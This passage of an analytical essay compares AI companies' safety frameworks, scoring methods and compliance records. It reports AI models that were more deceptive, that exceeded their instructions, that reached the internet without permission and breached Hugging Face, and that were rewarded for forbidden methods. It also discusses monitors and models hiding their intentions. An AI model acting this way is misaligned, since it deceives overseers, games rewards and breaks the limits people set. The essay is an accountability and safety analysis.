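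The strategy is for people and a model they trust to align a slightly more capable successor and assess whether it is safe. If it passes, it helps to align the next model. Nobody has to align a system far more capable than themselves in a single step, but each step depends on the earlier assessments.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, provides some of the best evidence for the first step. The researchers gave AI agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve several safety benchmarks at once without much loss of general ability. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to audits with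 longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the agents' best ones, and giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't help. But the researchers had to produce a method in one attempt, and the study compared their work with only the best of the agents' methods. They might have done better with weeks to experiment, as in ordinary research.

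The result still matters, because failures like these affect products now and human researchers are scarce. But it doesn't show that the strategy would work beyond human level. Every failure in the study already had a public benchmark, so the agents always had a score to improve. With a superintelligence, the hardest part may be finding out whether anything is wrong, and a model that deceives people successfully could get an excellent score for honesty. The larger models don't show that the strategy would work either, because a model with 4.7 times as many parameters isn't 4.7 times as capable, and people could still check its behaviour.

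*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines what could go wrong in the later steps. The helper model might sabotage the research, or people and AI together might find no way to align the next model and know they had failed. The paper concentrates on a less visible failure, in which the research looks convincing but contains a critical error that people and AI both miss. This could happen even if no model is trying to deceive anyone, because alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, where no clear test separates good work from bad.

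Invented numbers show why it matters whether the checkers share blind spots. Suppose 10% of safety assessments contain a critical error, and a checker catches 80% of these and never rejects a sound assessment. Out of 1,000 assessments, 900 sound ones and 20 flawed ones pass, so about 2.2% of those that pass are flawed. If a second checker independently catches 80% of the remaining errors, only four flawed assessments pass, or about 0.4%. If the second checker is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, the figure stays at 2.2%. Over ten generations of models, the chance of at least one undetected error is then

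1 − (1 − 0.022)^10 ≈ 0.20,

compared with about 0.04 for independent checkers. The real risk could be worse, because an error in one generation could corrupt the assessments of all the later ones.

The argument is a reason not to treat a convincing result as proof that the next model is safe. It isn't a reason to avoid using AI for alignment research in general, since human researchers also make errors that nobody notices, and they work more slowly. A company could plant known errors in alignment research, measure how many its checkers find, and decide in advance what detection rate it needs before it trains the next model. A low rate would show that the strategy was failing, but a high rate would be only moderately reassuring, because the test can't include kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

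### Whether anyone can write the plan in advance

Critics of the companies' efforts object that detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. Help Net Security reports that in August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up. That may be fast enough for a careless agent, but a much more capable system could do a lot of damage in half an hour. Automatic pauses partly answer this objection because they can prevent harm if the monitor notices the danger early enough, but they don't help against a system that hides its intentions.

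Developers must also decide what to do when tests find a problem. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. But thezvi quotes a report that OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. More training might remove the deception or teach the model to hide it, and better test results alone wouldn't show which had happened.

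Developers reply that nobody can write a complete plan for systems that don't exist. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company doesn't assume that theory alone can predict every future problem, and that it has to learn by testing systems in the real world. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives this some support. After a model pursued misaligned actions during internal use, OpenAI built a new monitor and replayed a small set of those situations. The monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be of low severity. Anthropic also revised its views after building prototypes. In May it doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within a year or two, but in October it planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon.

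This is a good argument against demanding every technical detail now, but a weaker one for going on to the next stage, because people can learn only from mistakes they survive. OpenAI's replay also tested situations the company already knew about. In August the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had "more evidence of alignment". It didn't say how much evidence would be enough, though even a plan built in stages can state that in advance.

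Others conclude that nobody should build such systems until a plan exists. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so people would get no second attempt. If they are right, building in stages would not let developers correct a failure at the superintelligence stage.

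OpenAI has moved some way towards this position. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as opposing fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". The remaining disagreement is mainly about the burden of proof. Under a ban, developers would have to convince scientists and the public before they began. OpenAI would keep developing more capable models while it gathers the evidence, and would have a large commercial interest in how it interprets that evidence. One difficulty for supporters of a ban is that some of the evidence needed to lift it may come only from experiments on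 increasingly capable models. They also need a way to stop developers who don't agree.

A fourth group doubts such systems are near. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They think people can stay in control with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what systems may do, and they would rather make society more resilient than build policy around superintelligence. If they are right, a detailed plan written now would probably not fit the systems eventually built, and researchers would have years to improve it.

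But a company can't use that argument if it forecasts a much shorter timeline. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams within months, and warns that progress could then outpace governance and safety measures. It has promised to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one.

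## Scoring the published documents

Reading the plans one at a time makes it hard to compare companies or to notice what all of them leave out. Several groups have therefore scored the frameworks. Each score depends on the scorers' choices about what to look for, how to judge vague wording and how much each item should count.

### From a checklist to a percentage

The simplest way to score a framework is to check whether it contains each element on a list. METR checked twelve frameworks for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and a procedure for updates. By a count from its results, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five each, and Cohere four. Anyone can repeat such a check quickly, but it can't distinguish between the six companies that have all nine elements, and it counts an intention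 as much as a firm commitment. For example, all twelve companies have the accountability element, which METR defines as "intentions" to set up oversight.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Such grades can separate strong provisions from weak ones. The paper does not apply the rubric to any company. Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria such as "robustness" do not specify which practices would satisfy them.

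Their own study for SaferAI, first published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, is far more detailed, with 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% if it barely acknowledges the subject, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75%, 90% or 100% for better treatments. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The researchers made 780 judgements across twelve companies and published the quotations and reasoning behind each one.

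OpenAI's definition of severe harm shows how a passage becomes part of a total. Three equally weighted criteria ask whether a company has defined its risk tolerance. OpenAI scored 50% for defining it in words, 10% for putting part of it in numbers and 0% for putting all of it in numbers, an average of 20%. This average counts for 80% of the score for setting a tolerance. The other 20% is for the process of choosing one, where OpenAI scored nothing:

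0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16.

Setting a tolerance in turn counts for 35% of a dimension called risk analysis and evaluation. The remaining 65% is for turning the tolerance into thresholds and required safeguards, where OpenAI scored 34%:

0.35 × 16 + 0.65 × 34 ≈ 28.

The overall score is the average of four such dimensions, which for OpenAI is 33%.

### What SaferAI's researchers found

The other three dimensions are risk identification (how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm), risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring), and risk governance (who decides and who checks).

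| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
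| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best practice of all peers | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The six companies whose documents include all nine of METR's elements score from 18% to 34% here, so they differ mostly in how much detail and commitment they give each element.

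The last row is for an imaginary company that copies the best provision any real company has on each criterion. It scores 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where good practices exist but few companies have adopted them. For example, NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills and G42 to annual external audits. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the frontier. In risk analysis, even the best provisions score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well.

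On some items, almost every company scored low. Nine of the twelve scored 0% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and none scored above 10%. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a dedicated workstream for this, but the 2025 version does not. Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 30%. No company scored above 10% on stating a measurable standard that its misuse safeguards must meet, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

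The scores apply to specific versions of the documents. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, because version 3 came out after the assessment period closed. Meta has also replaced its framework since it was scored. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its company ratings in July 2026, so the figures in the table aren't SaferAI's latest.

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost marks. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework illustrated its threshold on AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". xAI's draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the final version says that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. Detailed scoring can detect weakened commitments like these,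 but METR's checklist would probably miss them, because both of Google DeepMind's versions include a threshold.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside reviewers then graded the domains that matched their expertise, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

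| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Overall grade, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
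| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D− for safety frameworks, although neither has a framework. Reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams, so even in this domain, the grades reflect more than documents.

The best grade for existential safety is a D+, which the grade tables in the full report give to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind gets a D and the other six companies get an F. The text of the institute's web page, two-page summary and full report states that no company "exceeds C-", which is true but makes the results sound better than they are by suggesting that some company got a C−. The text also gives OpenAI an overall C+, whereas the tables give it a C. The tables look right, since OpenAI's score is just below 2.3, the value of a C+ on the institute's scale.

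Reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for controlling very advanced AI. These companies scored above the others because of their research and their support of outside researchers, which are also indicators in this domain, so even a D+ doesn't mean that reviewers found a plan.

The institute has published four editions. The first, in November 2024, covered six companies. The second, announced in Hardin's *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (2025), covered seven. The December 2025 edition added an eighth, and the current July edition added Mistral. Between December and July, Meta's overall grade rose, those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the other three stayed the same. No company scored above a C+ in either edition.

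Changes to the index may explain part of this movement. The 2026 edition added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade could fall without any change in its conduct. One new reviewer also joined the panel. The leaders improved slightly in existential safety, where The Independent reported that no company had scored above a D in December. At the time, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "jarring" for companies to pursue superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely.

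### How much the weights matter

SaferAI's researchers gave each of their four dimensions a quarter of the total. Equal weighting is a reasonable default, but someone who thinks good safeguards matter more than committees could reasonably choose differently. The table shows six totals recalculated from the published dimension scores. In each column, the three dimensions other than governance share the remaining weight equally.

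| Company | Governance 25% (as published) | Governance 10% | Governance 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3 | 31.3 | 37.2 |
| OpenAI | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| G42 | 24.3 | 21.5 | 27.0 |
| Meta | 21.3 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.5 | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Microsoft | 18.3 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

If governance counts for 10%, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, and G42 drops from third place to fifth. If it counts for 40%, Microsoft overtakes Google DeepMind. The top position changes easily. If *g* is the weight of governance, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in percentage points is

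(49 − 35)*g* + (88 − 98)(1 − *g*)/3,

where 88 and 98 are the companies' combined scores in the other three dimensions. The lead disappears when *g* is about 0.19, not far below the published 0.25.

Other results don't depend on the weights. OpenAI scores higher than Meta in all four dimensions, so no set of weights could put Meta ahead. For the same reason, Anthropic always ranks above G42. The scores therefore support the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI have fuller frameworks than most of their peers, but not that Anthropic's is better than OpenAI's.

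The weights inside a dimension matter too. The criterion on halting development counts for 20% of a group that makes up 65% of one dimension, or

0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20 = 3.25%

of the total. Anthropic scored 50% on it with version 2.2. If Anthropic had scored nothing on this criterion and the same on everything else, its total would have fallen by about 1.6 points, to just below OpenAI's. So a company could delete its promise to stop and lose fewer than two points out of a hundred. Many readers would consider that far too small a penalty for dropping the commitment that gives the others their force.

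### Whether the scorers agree

A score is more trustworthy if different people would arrive at it independently. In SaferAI's study, one researcher first scored three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This catches mistakes, but it doesn't show how much two people's scores would differ if they worked independently. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree, and say they published their reasoning so that readers can check each judgement and reach their own conclusions.

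The 50% that Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave xAI for halting development looks doubtful. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which they themselves call heavily hedged, yet Anthropic got the same score for its statement in version 2.2 that "we will pause training". METR doesn't credit xAI with any conditions for halting development. It does credit Google DeepMind with them, whereas SaferAI gave that company's framework only 10%. Some of the disagreement arises because METR asks whether a provision exists and SaferAI asks how binding it is. But xAI should have scored lower on SaferAI's stricter question than on METR's.

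The Future of Life Institute has seven reviewers, which should reduce the effect of any one person's opinion. But it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C is seven Cs or a mixture of Bs and Ds. The reviewers sometimes differed, as when they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

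Suppose, as an invented example, that the reviewers' overall scores for a company have a standard deviation of half a grade point. The average of seven such scores would have a standard error of

0.5 / √7 ≈ 0.19.

OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, so with that much uncertainty its fall from C+ to C would mean very little. xAI missed a D− by 0.05, so its F would be almost as doubtful. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is more than two full grade points and would still be meaningful. The institute could publish the spread of grades without naming anyone, so that readers know which differences to take seriously.

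The two instruments rank companies in a similar order. Five companies have both a SaferAI score and an index grade for a published framework, and the rankings agree on the order of nine of the ten possible pairs. The exception is Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead because its text was more explicit about how harm could occur and about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, an older scorecard that also considers practices outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

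This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence as a reference, though it left the grading to its own reviewers. If SaferAI's criteria omit something important, both rankings probably omit it too. The two groups also read different versions of some documents, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued new ones before June 2026.

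### Whether nuclear power is a fair standard

A company could object that these scores measure a young industry against industries with decades of experience. Airlines and reactor operators improved their safety rules after accidents, and they have long records of how often parts fail. AI developers have nothing similar for most catastrophic risks, so a score of 34% might be due more to the age of the field than to Anthropic.

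Stelling and colleagues accept that the field is young, but say they deliberately chose a demanding standard because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. Their best defense of that standard is the comparison between companies. The median governance score is 20%, but a company that adopted all its peers' best provisions would score 75%, so immature science can't be the only reason for the low scores. This defense is weaker for risk analysis, where such a company would still score only 39%.

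The reviewers of the AI Safety Index can be stricter still. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes Stuart Russell as wanting proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. This is a defensible goal given the stakes, but it could backfire as a test of a document. SaferAI's criteria give credit for a numerical risk tolerance, and a company could write down "one in a hundred million" without any way of estimating the risk. The oil companies Lee Clarke described did something similar with their recovery figures.

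### The scorers' own interests

SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning, so anyone can check G42's marks. The connection makes little difference to the finding about best practices, since leaving G42 out would lower the 54% to about 52%, calculated from the published scores and weights. It is more of a problem for G42's own rank, because advisers who know the criteria can help a client satisfy them on paper, even if nobody scores the client generously.

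Some of the Future of Life Institute's indicators reflect its own campaigns. The institute scores companies on whether they have endorsed its October 2025 statement against superintelligence, whether they completed its survey, and how they engage with safety legislation. A company might lose marks for opposing a bill it considers badly drafted.

The institute's main defence is that it doesn't set the grades. It says it chose reviewers who had expertise and no conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they received. But several reviewers hold strong views. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. Their views don't make the grades wrong, since people often become experts in a danger because they are concerned about it. Still, the low grades would be harder to dismiss if the panel included someone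 who doubts the danger.

The indicators that most obviously serve the institute's interests have little effect. Endorsing the statement and answering the survey are two of ten indicators in one of six domains. If all indicators in that domain counted equally, the two would account for

2/10 × 1/6 ≈ 3%

of the overall grade.

### Whether longer documents score better

A company can raise its score by writing more. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security infrastructure, including the encryption standards it uses, and got the top score of 74% for measures to protect a model's weights. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and got 0%. Amazon's security may well be better, but xAI would still have got 0% if its security were identical to Amazon's and it had chosen not to describe it.

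Stelling and colleagues reply that they selected practices which companies ought to document publicly. They think a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. To avoid favouring large companies, they assessed only the frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered every public document, which could help companies that publish a lot of research.

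This solution distorts scores in a different way, because SaferAI's rules give no credit for commitments made outside a company's framework. For example, Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR prevents Anthropic from blocking METR's publications. This is close to the promise on which all twelve frameworks scored 0%, but it would receive no credit because it isn't in Anthropic's framework.

Disclosure affects the AI Safety Index as well. Axios reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey and took the bottom four places. This may be because careless companies are less willing to answer questions about safety, or because companies that stay silent get too little credit for what they do. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. Critics can fairly say that the grades partly measure openness, but openness is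 valuable because nobody outside a company can rely on a precaution they don't know about.

More troublingly, companies may write their plans just to score well. Any of them could copy its rivals' best paragraphs and reach 54% without changing anything in its laboratories. The oil companies with near-identical spill plans show that this can happen. Stelling and colleagues admit that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation, but think it can also encourage real improvement. Both effects are plausible, and the scores can't distinguish between them.

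### A score for text and a score for conduct

All of these difficulties arise because the score measures a company's document rather than its conduct, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Their method can underrate a company with strong private practices and a thin document, and overrate one that writes detailed commitments and ignores them. It also can't establish that a written process is a good one. A company could earn marks for defining a threshold but set it so high that no dangerous model would reach it, or promise an external audit and hire an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise.

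The AI Safety Index tries to go beyond published documents. Its risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have run, and its current harms domain includes safety benchmarks and reported incidents. But the institute can't verify most of what companies report and has to assume that their official statements are true. The index's findings also show how much a company's conduct can differ from its written policies. Reviewers gave Meta reasonable marks for the quality of its whistleblowing policy but marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

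This limit is more serious for some uses of a framework than for others. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between learning how to manage new risks and letting outsiders hold a company to account, and conclude that current frameworks suit the first purpose better. A low score is a weak criticism of a company that is still learning, because it has good reason to keep its wording flexible. Yet California can fine a company for violating its own framework, which makes sense only if the text is meant to be binding. For that purpose, a low score is a serious criticism, because few actions would clearly violate a vague promise. A high score shows only that the company has written down something specific enough for others to check.

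## Whether companies did what their plans said

Outsiders can check whether a company followed its plan only if the plan's promises rule something out and there is evidence of what the company did. Anthropic once promised to pause training until a particular security standard was in place, and it would have broken that promise by continuing to train without the standard. A promise to take risks seriously rules out almost nothing, so a company can hardly break it.

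A company that promises only good intentions can have a better compliance record than one that makes exact commitments, because people can more easily tell when an exact commitment has been broken. A company can also keep every promise in its plan and still cause harm through work that the plan doesn't cover.

### The commitments to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights and reporting on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

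The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7%, and no other company scored above 53.3%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%.

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is a single indicator. Two of the researchers scored everything independently before the team settled their differences, and they disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements. They describe their 75.6% agreement as substantial. But two people who each answered yes at random 53% of the time would agree on about

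0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 50%

of the judgements, so the scorers got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. One of them, for example, commits companies "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, because only one of the eight, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could protect its weights well, disclose nothing about it and score zero. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting their weights. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it describes. Three companies met two of the three indicators, which leaves one each for the other two that scored above zero, or 8 out of a possible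 48.

A high score doesn't prove much either. Companies had their highest average, 92.2%, for marking audio and images as made by AI, but half of them earned full marks because they made no audio or image models. The four indicators for this marking are worth 13 percentage points, more than a third of the total for a company that scored 36.7%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected.

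The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed behind the leaders had no obligations under them. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

The commitment on public reporting is the fairest test because it required publication. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, and all but Apple reported uses they considered inappropriate. But even OpenAI got no credit for reporting its model's limitations. Wang and colleagues point out that companies have a market incentive to describe capabilities, so this record mainly shows that companies publish information that also helps them sell their products. The study examined one flagship model per company, so it can't show whether every release had a report or whether reports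 came out on time.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, some of the highest scores reflect what the companies would have done anyway.

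### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 included a promise that was much easier to check, because it required a document by a set date. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In December, ten months after the deadline, METR still counted only twelve frameworks from twenty signatories. Some of the other eight may have had little time to write one before the deadline, since the UK government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last added names on 7 February 2025. Signing late doesn't explain why they still had no framework in December.

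The pledge required each company's framework to set out the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and how the company would stay below them, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

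Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, published an assessment of the sixteen original signatories. According to its press release, reprinted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, "failed to live up to every component of the promise". This probably means that they failed on at least one part rather than on every part, since xAI had issued a draft framework that month and Meta had published one by March at the latest.

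The promise not to develop or deploy has a weakness that a deadline would not fix, because each company sets its own thresholds. Three of the twelve published frameworks contain no capability thresholds, so no ability those companies' models acquire can cross one.

### A promise with a number in it

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control systems smarter than themselves. It pledged the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later it disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly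 when he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

Checking whether OpenAI was on track to provide the 20% requires a schedule, which the company never gave. Suppose it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, so that it owed the effort 20 units by July 2027. On an even schedule, it would have owed 5 units a year, or about 4 by the time the team closed. If OpenAI had planned to provide most of the 20 units in the last year, it might have owed only 1 or 2 by then. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team which schedule applied.

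OpenAI probably broke its pledge, though the wording leaves it room to deny this. The team's failure to get near 20% in ten months does not prove it. The refusals and the disbanding are better evidence, because OpenAI was unlikely to be saving computing power for a team it was about to close. It could have used the rest of the 20% for similar work elsewhere in the company, but it would have to publish figures to show that. A numerical promise is easy to check only if the company also gives a schedule and a method of counting, and then publishes figures on what it used.

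### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic has the best record of following a framework when a threshold became relevant. In May 2025, its policy required ASL-3, its third level of protection, if a model had reached a threshold or if Anthropic hadn't yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. Anthropic didn't know whether Claude Opus 4, released that month, had crossed its threshold for weapons, so it applied the ASL-3 protections.

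Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* presents the activation as a proactive decision and says the policy allowed the company to "err on the side of caution". But by the company's summary of the rule, it may have had little choice, because it couldn't place the model safely below the threshold. That makes the case stronger evidence for the framework, since the policy put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, and Anthropic acted accordingly.

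Anthropic introduced substantial protections. In addition to weapons classifiers and bounties for getting around them, it added more than 100 security controls, mainly against sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups. One control required two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, so copying such a large file would take a thief a long time and staff would be more likely to notice.

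The framework is the most likely reason for all this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the company began preparing before it had a model that needed the protections, because it expected one soon. No public accident had forced it to act. *Time* reported that Anthropic's evaluators had found the model might help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical forum post from the same day. A framework is supposed to make test results like this lead to safeguards.

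But following the framework was fairly easy for Anthropic in this case. The safeguards were ready, the classifiers needed only moderate extra computing power, and Anthropic released the model. The episode shows that the company would install safeguards it had already built, but not what it would have done if they had been a year away. Anthropic has since dropped the promise that would have applied in that case.

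### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI has also applied safeguards before it was sure a model needed them. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and more work with outside experts. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

The release led to a dispute about what the High rating required. Critics accused OpenAI of leaving out required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour during heavy internal use (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber abilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that autonomy.

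The text of the OpenAI framework partly supports both sides. Its list of safeguards for a High model includes protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", without any condition about autonomy. That condition appears in the next column, in a description of the risk. On a plain reading, the critics are right. But a separate table requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models with both long-range autonomy and a High rating. That rule would add little if every model rated High for cybersecurity already needed such safeguards.

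Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the argument, because OpenAI wrote the rule, interprets it and decides whether a model is autonomous enough for it to apply. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan in July that the model behind the Hugging Face breach clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

### The summer of 2026

The breach of Hugging Face and the decisions about Astra overlapped in time, so the order of events matters when judging what caused what.

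| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices AI agents reaching the internet without permission during internal work |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity by agents. Staff on call decide not to stop the evaluation |
| July | Agents breach Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion and announces it |
| The following week | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
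| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause and says its largest planned run is on hold |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the breach |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and describes a restricted release |

The warnings in May and June come from OpenAI's report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that agents in some training runs earned rewards after reaching their goals by methods they weren't supposed to use, which may have taught them to try those methods again. OpenAI had promised the report in August and published it within about a week, even though it contained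 damaging admissions.

### Whether the framework covered the breach

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse requests so that it could measure their full abilities, and it wasn't selling them in that form. The testing a framework depends on can therefore be the most dangerous thing a company does with a model.

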